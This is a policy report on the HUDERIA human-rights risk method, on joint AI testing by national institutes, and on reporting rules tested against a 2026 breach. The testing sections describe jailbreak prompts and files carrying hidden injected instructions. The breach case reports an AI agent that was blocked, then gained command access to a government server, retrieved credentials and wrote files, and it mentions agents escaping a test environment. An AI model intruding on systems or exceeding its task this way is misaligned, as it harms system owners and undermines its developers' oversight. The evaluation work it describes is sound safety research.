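HUDERIA grew out of a proposal submitted in September 2021 by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI. The institute's *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* already combined an analysis of context, talks with affected people, an impact assessment and a plan for reducing harm. The Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted the finished method on 28 November 2024, and the organisation's ministers approved it three months later.

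The current edition, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), describes four steps:

1. **Context-based risk analysis (COBRA).** A team describes the system, looks for conditions that make harm more likely, and lists the possible effects on people's rights. It then decides whether the risk is large enough to justify the remaining steps, and whether anyone should build the system at all.
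2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The team consults people whom the system may affect. It also considers how its own members' backgrounds might cause them to miss something.
3. **Risk and impact assessment.** The team works out how each harm could happen and grades it.
4. **Mitigation plan.** The team decides what to do about each harm, who is responsible, and how people can complain. It repeats the assessment when the system or its surroundings change.

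The team grades each harm on four variables. **Scale** is how serious the harm is for those who suffer it. **Scope** is how many people it affects and for how long. **Reversibility** is how fully those people can be restored to their earlier situation. These three make up severity, and the fourth variable is **probability**. HUDERIA therefore treats risk as a combination of severity and probability, much as the AI Act does, rather than using the management definition in ISO 31000.

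To assess scope, the team should consider both how many people the system affects and what share of a vulnerable group it affects. For example, a benefits system might reach only a small part of a country's population but most of its poorest people.

### A welfare-fraud system, step by step

All figures and grades in this example are invented. A welfare agency wants software that estimates the risk of fraud for each of 50,000 households receiving benefits. The software would flag 1,000 households a year, and the agency would stop their payments while it investigates.

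Tests on old cases suggest that 800 of the 1,000 would be innocent. Of those, 500 would be single-parent households, although only 10,000 such households are on benefits. The software would wrongly flag 5 per cent of single-parent households and 0.75 per cent of the others.

To assess the context, the agency goes through the 34 questions on risk factors in the COBRA material. One is whether the training data contain patterns of discrimination. They do, because past investigators concentrated on single parents. Another is how directly the system influences decisions. In this case, a high score stops a family's income. The Council of Europe links public benefits to seven areas of concern, including privacy, discrimination, social protection and children.

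The agency also has to answer the "zero questions" about whether AI suits the problem. If most overpayments happen because people misunderstand a form, a clearer form might save more money and harm nobody. The assessment could end there, but suppose the agency decides to continue.

**Engagement.** Staff meet benefit recipients and a legal advice centre. They learn that many families have no savings and fall behind on rent within a month of losing a payment. The agency had assumed that it could correct any mistake by repaying the money later.

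**Assessment.** The agency grades four harms from 1 to 4. For reversibility, 4 means that nobody can undo the harm.

| Harm | Scale | Scope | Reversibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An innocent family loses its home after its payments stop | 4 | 1 (up to ten families a year) | 4 | 2 |
| Innocent households go without payments for weeks | 3 | 2 (800 households a year) | 2 | 4 |
| Single parents face far more investigations than others | 3 | 3 (10,000 households) | 3 | 4 |
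| Every household has to submit extra documents | 1 | 4 (50,000 households) | 1 | 4 |

**Mitigation.** HUDERIA ranks responses to harm from best to worst: avoid, mitigate, restore and compensate. The agency can avoid the first two harms by continuing to pay households until an investigator has confirmed fraud. It can mitigate the third by retraining the software without data that stand in for single parenthood, then measuring the error rates again. If it has already stopped a family's payments by mistake, it should restore them and correct the family's record. It should compensate the family for losses it cannot reverse. Before launch, the agency asks the zero questions again, because the software may not be worth using if it still wrongly flags hundreds of families.

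### Can anyone score a rights violation?

One objection to this kind of grading is that rights violations are not like product hazards. An engineer can reasonably accept a part that fails once in a million uses, but a family has a right to fair treatment even if the agency treats the other 49,999 households well. A court would not dismiss the family's case because the average harm was small. There is also no common unit for comparing losing a home with filling in a form.

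The welfare example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the agency adds up the first three grades and multiplies the sum by probability:

risk score = (scale + scope + reversibility) × probability

The investigations of single parents score (3 + 3 + 3) × 4 = 36, and the missing payments score 28. The extra documents score (1 + 4 + 1) × 4 = 24. The loss of a home scores (4 + 1 + 4) × 2 = 18, so the agency would deal with the extra documents first.

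This formula is one option under HUDERIA. The Council of Europe lets the authorities or the project team choose between numbers, a matrix, fixed rules and their own judgement in words. It advises them to consider grave harms to a few people as well as mild harms to many. The agency could follow this advice by making it a rule to deal first with any harm graded 4 for both scale and reversibility, whatever its total score, which would put homelessness first.

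A team uses the grades only to decide how thorough the assessment should be and which harms to deal with first. A low grade does not make a violation lawful, and the mitigation plan must take account of legal obligations. The same three components of severity appear in the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, so they were not simply borrowed from product safety.

This answers the objection only in part. In the triage step, assessors still consider whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks, the kind of trade-off the objection is about. They also consider separately whether the use is incompatible with human rights, but HUDERIA gives no test for deciding this. An agency that used the bad formula could still truthfully report that it had followed HUDERIA. The Council of Europe wrote in 2024 that Article 16 should enable "a methodology with concrete and objective criteria".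 HUDERIA names the criteria but does not define a high or low grade for any of them.

### The fundamental rights assessment in the AI Act

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to do a similar assessment, whereas Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks. Article 27 applies to public bodies, to private companies that provide public services, and to any company that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that uses hiring software must therefore do the assessment, but a supermarket chain that uses the same software does not have to.

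| | HUDERIA | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Any organisation that wants to | The deployers listed above |
| Which systems | Any AI system | High-risk uses in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| When | From the design stage, with regular reviews | Before first use, with updates when the facts change |
| Grading of harm | Scale, scope, reversibility and probability | No set method |
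| Affected people | An optional step for consulting them | No duty to consult them |
| Whether to use AI at all | The zero questions | No such question |
| Who sees it | The organisation decides; HUDERIA encourages publication where appropriate | The market surveillance authority; for public bodies, usually also the public, in summary |

An Article 27 assessment has six parts. The deployer describes:

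- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if a risk materialises, including how it will handle complaints

The deployer sends the results to the authority on a template that the AI Office has to supply. The deployer can reuse an earlier assessment, or one by the provider, if the case is similar. If it has already assessed the system under data protection law, it only has to add what is missing. Public bodies also enter a summary in the EU's database of high-risk systems, where the public can read it, except for uses in areas such as policing and border control.

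The fraud-scoring software would probably fall under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, because Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. If the agency is in an EU country and has completed HUDERIA, it already knows which groups are at risk and what it will do for them. It would still have to state how long and how often it plans to use the software. The Council of Europe says one of HUDERIA's aims is compatibility with the EU's assessment, but a HUDERIA file does not count as proof of compliance under any EU rule.

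An agency that takes HUDERIA seriously will examine more than Article 27 requires. Article 27 does not require the agency to consider whether a clearer form would work better, or to speak to any benefit recipients. But it does require the agency to do the assessment and show it to an authority, whereas an agency using HUDERIA could abandon the work if the findings became embarrassing.

The legal duty in Article 27 also has weaknesses. Like the other duties for Annex III systems, it does not apply until December 2027, and public authorities have longer to comply for most older systems. Article 99 does not list it among the duties that carry fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover, and each member state decides whether and how far authorities can fine public bodies.

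### Who uses HUDERIA

No government appears to have made HUDERIA compulsory or published an assessment based on it, and there is no clear public record of a completed pilot. The Council of Europe launched a HUDERIA Academy and an online platform on 16 June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA Methodology for risk and impact assessment* (2025). These may help organisations learn the method, but they do not show that anyone has applied it to a real system.

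The method was also hard to apply at first because it came without detailed tools. Ministers approved the first part of the more detailed "HUDERIA Model" on 25 February 2026. It covers only COBRA and contains the 34 questions, 17 areas of concern with examples of AI-related risks, and a list of sectors. As of April 2026, the material on consulting people and dividing up responsibilities was due later that year. A team at the third step therefore has definitions of scale and scope but no ready-made levels for grading them.

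The Council of Europe says that HUDERIA is neither an aid to interpreting the convention nor a means of implementing it, and that its questions and lists are not minimum standards or examples of best practice. These disclaimers probably made the method easier for governments to accept, since none of them has to change its existing approach. But they also mean that a state cannot use HUDERIA to prove that it meets Article 16, which removes one of the better reasons for adopting it.

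## Joint testing by the network of national AI institutes

HUDERIA leaves each team to judge how likely and how serious a harm is. For AI models, teams can base some of that judgement on measurements, such as how often a model helps with a crime when asked. National AI institutes are trying to agree on how to take such measurements. They published three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025 and a set of common practices in July 2026, all of which are voluntary.

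### From two institutes to ten members

The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023. TIME reported that the governments wanted the technical capacity to test the most advanced models themselves. They agreed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, explore staff exchanges, and share information as far as national law and contracts allowed. A company that lets one institute test an unreleased model may forbid it by contract to pass on the results.

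In May 2024 a wider group of governments signed a statement of intent in Seoul. Germany and Italy signed it and were potential members of the planned network, but the US government announced in September that Kenya would take the last place instead, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*. The network started work in San Francisco that November, with institutes or offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called its members "technical organisations". The Commission's member, the AI Office, is also a regulator and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

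In December 2025 the members met in San Diego under a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names, becoming the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST.

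The new name reflects a narrower purpose. In 2024 the members wanted to understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the current focus as the science behind AI evaluation. National interests still play a role. NIST (2026) promised that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

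The network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance on testing. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members as before and says they will next work on further common practices, especially for AI agents.

### What the 2024 statement leaves open

At the launch, the members endorsed a statement on risk assessment that the AI Office had coordinated with the UK. Under the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), an assessment should be:

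- actionable: the result should lead to suitable countermeasures, for instance by comparing the risk with a tolerance level
- transparent: assessors should disclose their methods and results as far as safety, privacy and commercial interests allow
- comprehensive: they should use a variety of methods and consider many kinds of real-world harm, including the effects of very wide use
- multistakeholder: they should involve people from different fields and sectors, including those whom the system may affect
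- iterative: they should repeat the assessment during development and keep watching for harm after release
- reproducible: outsiders should be able, as far as possible, to repeat the assessment and check it

The statement sets no risk thresholds and does not name anyone to set them. Members "retain flexibility" to adapt assessments and to make their own trade-offs between risks and benefits. If all ten institutes found that a model wrote a convincing phishing email 5 per cent of the times it was asked to, one government could tolerate this and another could ask the developer to delay the release without either contradicting the statement.

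The members did not define "risk" either. They suggest setting priorities by severity and likelihood, the two elements in the AI Act's definition of risk, but also by how well society could cope.

Transparency can also make later tests less useful. If an institute publishes its questions so that others can reproduce the result, developers may train their next models on them. Canada's institute discusses this in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of the country's innovation ministry, ISED. The institute argues for as much transparency as possible but, according to UK AISI, would withhold sensitive details such as datasets on chemical weapons and methods for bypassing a model's safeguards.

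### Why a shared definition is not enough

Governments can agree on a definition by adopting shared wording, but measurements are harder to align because two institutes that use the same definition can still get different numbers.

In this invented example, two institutes test the hiring software. They agree that the "wrongful rejection rate" is the share of qualified applicants over fifty whom the software rejects, and they use the same 400 CVs from such applicants. The first institute counts 100 rejections, or 25 per cent. The second uses a program that cuts each CV off after two pages. Older applicants tend to have longer CVs, so some of their qualifications never reach the software, and it rejects 140 applicants, or 35 per cent. A shared catalogue of metrics, like the one the EU and the United States promised in 2022, would not have prevented this difference. The institutes have to compare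 the text that the software received.

They can also differ over how to count repeated attempts. AI models choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a problem once and fail the next time. If its chance of success is 30 per cent on each attempt, its average score is 30 per cent. But its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is much higher:

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97

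An institute needs the 97 per cent figure to assess whether a criminal could eventually get a working cyberattack out of the model, while a company looking for a reliable assistant needs the 30 per cent figure. Either could appear in a report as the "success rate".

### Three institutes test one model

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024, which also fulfilled the promise in the UK-US memorandum. They chose Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, and well-known public tests that were probably already too easy for it, because they wanted to compare procedures more than to learn about the model. These are the main scores in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*:

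| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K), per cent correct | 89.9 at first, 96.2 after corrections | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| Reading comprehension, with some unanswerable questions (SQuAD 2.0), F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

In the maths test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same examples, yet the model made almost three times as many mistakes in Singapore's first results as in the American ones. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and how long they let the model reason. After corrections, Singapore's score was within 0.2 points of the American one.

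The gap in reading comprehension arose instead because the institutes had deliberately written different prompts. The US institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two gave basic ones. The US score was more than nine points above the British one.

A prompt can raise this kind of score even if the model understands the text no better. The F1 score combines precision, here the share of the words in the model's answer that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave:

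F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the correct answer is "Lyon" and the model writes "Lyon France", precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and the F1 score is about 0.67. Telling the model to answer as briefly as possible could raise the F1 score to 1.

None of the three reading scores is the single correct one. The American score is arguably closer to what the model can do with expert help, and the British score is closer to what an ordinary user gets. The institutes suggested reporting how scores vary across prompts.

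The US team also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had supplied worked examples in English for every language, which may have hurt the model's performance in the other languages. The institutes concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Ten languages and an automated grader

Native speakers had a much larger role in the second exercise, in early 2025. Every member except the US took part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking", or tricking a model into ignoring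 its safeguards.

Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and other institutes judged the answers in the languages their staff knew. Australia and Japan also each ran the tests in one language. The exercise is therefore better evidence about whether graders agree than about whether institutes would get the same scores if they ran the tests independently.

On average, people judged 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly slightly worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 per cent. Surprisingly, though, both models protected privacy less well in English than in several other languages.

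A third AI model graded the same answers. Its verdict differed from the human one in these shares of cases:

| Language | Disagreement between AI grader and people |
|---|---|
| English, Cantonese, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

Most often, the grader accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. One prompt asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model explained the practical requirements and recommended talking to a professional. The AI grader accepted this answer, but the human judge thought that so much detail encouraged the test. The human verdicts were not perfect either, since annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

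Translation caused problems that better wording could not fix, because laws differ between countries. The Canadian team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by Canadian law. One copyright prompt involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the prompt no longer tested what its writers intended. Even if two countries define an intellectual property violation in the same way, they can correctly reach opposite verdicts on the same answer.

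### Testing agents

The same nine members published a third exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls it the network's largest at that point. Singapore led one strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led another on cyberattacks.

For the first strand, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email. Some tasks were plainly criminal. Others were harmless, but a file or website the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third group, the agent could easily cause harm through carelessness, for example when asked to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

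On average, human judges passed 46 per cent of the larger model's attempts and 23 per cent of the smaller model's. With 156 tasks and a pass rate near one half, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so small differences between languages could be due to chance.

The pass rate also mixed safety with competence. An agent failed if it refused a harmless task, or in some cases if it could not use its tools. In Farsi, however, agents sometimes seemed safer because they could not carry out the hidden instructions, and the Canadian team expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

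The institutes' accounts of the same test differ. Canada's chapter on Farsi gives the larger model's pass rate in English as 57.1 per cent, while France's chapter on French gives it as 60 per cent. The teams may have differed in how they counted tasks that nobody could classify. For example, 89 passes out of 156 tasks is 57.1 per cent, but excluding eight unclassifiable tasks would raise the figure to 60.1 per cent.

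Automated graders did worse than in the second exercise, although the two exercises used different models and tasks. One disagreed with people in about 23 per cent of cases on average and the other in about 28 per cent. They were usually too lenient. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and both graders classified the request as harmless.

In the cyber strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two other models 119 puzzles in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text. They started from identical settings, with ten attempts per puzzle, and then changed one setting at a time. The choice of puzzles affected the results most. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text it could process produced almost no extra successes.

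A single attempt was still a poor guide to what a model could do. One model solved 45 of the 79 puzzles in the easier set on some attempts but not on others. Faults in the set-up may also have made the models look weaker than they were. A keyword search found signs of such faults, such as missing files, in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. Four of the ten attempts at one puzzle failed because the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py".

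Seah and colleagues also mixed up the two models when they summarised the results. Their detailed analysis shows that the model they call E got worse when they increased the randomness of its output, while F hardly changed. Their list of key findings reverses this, as does UK AISI's summary. An institute that relied on either summary would adjust the wrong model.

These models are now old, and current graders may well be better. But people made the errors in code, translation and set-up, so newer models will not automatically remove them.

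### The practices agreed in 2026

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends practices that address many of these problems. The practices are for outside evaluators who test models for governments and companies.

| Problem in the joint tests | Recommended practice |
|---|---|
| Programs misread answers or cut off reasoning | Try small runs first, keep full logs, and record the settings and the versions of the model and code |
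| Refined prompts gave higher scores | Score all answers in the same way; vary the prompts only where the aim is to find out what each model can do |
| AI graders missed harmful answers | Check graders against human judgements on a representative sample |
| Results changed from one attempt to the next | Repeat each question, report the uncertainty and explain how the attempts add up to a score |
| Faulty set-ups caused failures | Read the transcripts, especially of failures, and consider repeating the affected runs |

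Evaluators who refine their prompts should also split the questions into separate sets. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of them to adjust the prompts and reserving 20 to 30 per cent for the final score, plus a handful for first experiments. Otherwise evaluators may choose a prompt that happens to suit the questions they tested it on, which would inflate the score.

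Before choosing a test, evaluators should decide what they want to measure. The network gives the example of hiring software. One employer may want to miss as few strong candidates as possible, while another may want to let through as few unqualified ones as possible, so they need different measures. Neither measure would show whether the software rejects older applicants more often, which an evaluator would have to test separately.

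The guidance covers less than the joint tests did. It has no section on translation. It leaves out tests of safeguards, the main subject of the second exercise, and refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of agents, the subject of the third. The members agreed on how to produce a score, but the guidance does not cover how to interpret the results, and they have not yet agreed on that.

The US contributed a great deal, although it is not listed among the participants in the second and third exercises. The network's guidance builds mainly on NIST AI 800-2, a document on automated tests that NIST released as a draft, open for comment until March 2026, and repeatedly refers readers to it for detail. A voluntary American document is therefore the main starting point for practices that the EU's AI Office also supports.

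### Would another country's regulator accept the result?

Under the EU's Code of Practice, the model evaluations that the AI Act requires must have internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (others can obtain the same result). The network's practices would help a provider with all three. For example, small trial runs and full logs could reveal that a program was cutting CVs short.

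But the network's tests have a different purpose from the evaluations in the Act. The institutes tested models that were already public, mostly withheld which model got which score, and concentrated on improving their testing methods. Evaluations under the Code have to help justify releasing a particular model. No joint test has required the institutes to agree on whether a model was safe enough to release.

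No member appears to have promised to accept another's test results. The published summary of the UK-US memorandum, the joint statement and the 2026 guidance contain no such promise. A mutual recognition agreement for AI models, like those for some goods, would require a common testing method. A regulator would also have to trust the foreign institute's competence, see its logs, and have legal permission to rely on its work.

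Informal use of an institute's findings is much more likely. If Singapore's institute tested a model's safeguards, the provider could include the findings in its report to the AI Office. The AI Office could give them weight, ask for the logs, repeat the test or disregard them. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the office's own staff ran some of the cyber tests, so the office is in a good position to judge such evidence. The pilot is a good reason to ask for the logs, because Singapore's first maths score looked plausible until the three teams compared results.

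Recognition would help model developers more than companies that build products on their models. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that much evaluation research has dealt with models, while people use applications built on them. Even if all ten institutes had tested the underlying model and found no problems, a company selling hiring software in Lyon would still have to measure how many qualified applicants over fifty its product rejects.

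## A test case: the 2026 breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into an Australian government data portal. The government learned of it in September from an email OpenAI sent to a public inbox. The agent was looking for statistics, and the direct effects were small. But the developer and the victim were in different countries, so the breach is a good test of whether existing rules would get a warning across a border.

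### What the agent did

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products and that it did not plan to release. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's account of the model's task, which was to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI expected the model to use published figures.

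The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, operates the site. When the site blocked its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read internal files and source code, retrieved credentials and wrote files to the server.

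OpenAI found related activity on three other government sites. Agents used an exposed access key on one run by the Victorian Department of Health, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the information there should have been accessible. OpenAI reports no access to individuals' records on the other two sites, and the material downloaded from one of them, the health institute's, appears to have been public.

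This is how the news reached the government, mostly according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, after reviewing old training and evaluation runs |
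| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and tells the national cyber security centre |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

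(Albanese dated the breach to 18 June. It happened between about four and five in the morning in Australia, when it was still 18 June in California.)

OpenAI emailed Services Australia 83 days after the breach and 29 days after documenting it. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The email was still inaccurate. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but less than three weeks later it issued a public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), with an account in which the model had retrieved some. Kwon now thinks it is better to send partial information early, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

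In his *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Albanese said there was no evidence that the breach had affected any individual or spread to the rest of the agency's network. He later called the direct implications "minor". The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* similarly considers the breach's immediate effects less significant than what it revealed about how poorly prepared Australia was.

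### Hazard or incident?

The breach is at or near the bottom of the OECD's scale, which runs from hazard to disaster. Nobody was injured, no personal data appear to have leaked, and the portal is a statistics site whose failure would not stop anyone's treatment. The remaining possibility is harm to property, which in the OECD's sense includes financial loss. Services Australia's security staff spent days, and at least one night, investigating and repairing the server. The breach is an AI incident if the cost of that work counts as financial loss. Otherwise it is an AI hazard, since an agent that can run commands on a government server could plausibly do real damage next time.

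The second reading seems slightly better, because almost any hazard takes up somebody's time, and if that time counted as harm, very few events would be classed as hazards. But the AI Incident Database, a public collection that the OECD used as a source for its form, records the breach as an incident and the agency as a victim on its page *Services Australia*.

Either way, the OECD form's seven mandatory fields are easy to fill in:

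| Mandatory field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | AI agent gained unauthorised access to a government statistics portal |
| Description | During internal training, a model got around access blocks, ran commands on the server, and read and wrote files |
| How the AI system relates to the incident | Direct cause |
| Submitter | OpenAI's security team, with an email address |
| Supporting material | Logs of the agent's commands |
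| Severity | Hazard |
| Type of harm | Economic or property harm (potential) |

This report would be valid without naming Australia, Services Australia or the date. But OpenAI would have had nowhere to send it.

### The AI Act and the exemption for research

Article 73 of the AI Act, on serious incidents involving high-risk systems, would not have applied. An agent that looks up health spending is not in any of the high-risk classes, OpenAI had not put it on the EU market, and none of the harms that define a serious incident had occurred. The duties for high-risk systems had also not started. If the agent had broken into a French statistics portal instead, there would still have been no duty to report the breach, although a national authority would have existed to receive a report.

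It is harder to say whether Article 55, on general-purpose models with systemic risk, applies. The article has applied to new models since August 2025 and is not limited to incidents inside the EU, and OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice that sets the reporting deadlines. We assume here that the internal model was powerful enough to belong to this class, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

Much then depends on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development on a model before anyone places it on the market. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers argue this exemption covers tests like OpenAI's. The argument is strong on its face, since OpenAI was still training the model and had no plans to release it.

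There are two objections to this. One is that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and this agent was operating on the live internet. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI *system* for its intended purpose, meant to gather data and check that the system conforms with the Act, and a training exercise about skin medicines hardly fits that definition.

The better reply depends on what counts as the same model. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its main training run and including any later development by the provider. If OpenAI's experimental model was a further-trained version of one it already sold in Europe, the Commission could argue that the model was on the market and that Article 55 applied throughout. This argument fails if OpenAI trained the model from scratch. OpenAI has described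 the model only as experimental and internal, so outsiders cannot tell which is true.

Even without the exemption, the breach would have been reportable only if it counted as a serious incident. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks, and running commands on someone else's server without permission is plausibly one, but it is doubtful whether this one was "serious". If it was, OpenAI would have had to report it within five days of learning of its model's involvement, so by 17 August at the latest. The report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, and the Act does not oblige the Office to inform a government outside the EU.

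### California and New York

OpenAI is based in California, where the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The definition includes four kinds of event:

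- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm; such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

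Even if OpenAI's model was large enough, the Medicare breach would not qualify. It arguably involved a loss of control, but nobody was hurt. The agent got around the portal's defences, not OpenAI's, and OpenAI has not reported that the agent tried to deceive it. State officials thought that even the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment, fell below the threshold.

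The definition doesn't require the harm to happen in California, so a death in Melbourne could count. But Australia might not hear about it through this channel, because the law lets the state pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't list foreign governments. A possible exception is that if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force with jurisdiction. In an emergency abroad that could perhaps mean a foreign police force, but the breach of the statistics portal posed no such risk.

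New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline of 72 hours, and its reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to events in 2026.

It probably would not have covered the breach anyway. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. An agent that breaks into a server to finish a research task is a fair example of such behaviour, although someone would still have had to show the greater risk. Before the law took effect, New York amended it, largely to match California's definition. Companies ask for this kind of alignment, and in this case it narrowed the definition.

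The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance around the world. New York's amendment is an early example.

### Australia's own laws

Australia had three relevant reporting duties in June 2026. None of them applied to OpenAI.

Operators of critical infrastructure must report cyber incidents to the government within 12 hours if the impact is significant and within 72 hours if it is less serious. A public statistics portal probably does not count as critical infrastructure. Other affected businesses may report voluntarily to the National Cyber Security Coordinator, and the law encourages them to do so even if they are unsure whether a cyber incident has occurred, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers.

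Part 3 of Australia's newest cyber law, the *Cyber Security Act 2024* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024), deals with ransomware. It requires a business that pays a ransom to report the payment within 72 hours (Parliament of Australia, *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25*), but OpenAI's agent did not demand money.

The Privacy Act requires organisations to notify the privacy regulator and the people affected of a serious leak of personal information. According to the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2024), organisations have 30 days to assess a suspected leak and must then notify as soon as practicable. The agent apparently saw no personal information, so the Act did not require notification.

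The deeper problem is that these duties mostly fall on the victim, and a 12-hour deadline is of little use if the victim never notices the breach. Kwon agreed with a suggestion at the inquiry that Services Australia might never have discovered this one if OpenAI had not written. Once its staff knew, they moved fairly quickly and reported the breach on the same day they confirmed the weakness.

### The result under each set of rules

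The deadlines in this table assume that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August. Several of the duties did not apply, so their deadlines are hypothetical.

| Rules | In force for this breach? | Is it a reportable incident? | Who reports to whom | By when | Would Australia have been told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definitions and form | Voluntary | Hazard, or incident if repair costs count | Anyone, to the OECD or an authority that adopts the form | No deadline | No |
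| AI Act, Article 73 | Not in practice before December 2027 | No | Provider, to a national authority in the EU | 27 August | No |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Yes, unless the research exemption applies | Possibly, as a cybersecurity breach | Provider, to the AI Office | 17 August | No |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | No | Developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 27 August | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Probably not | Large developer, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 15 August | No |
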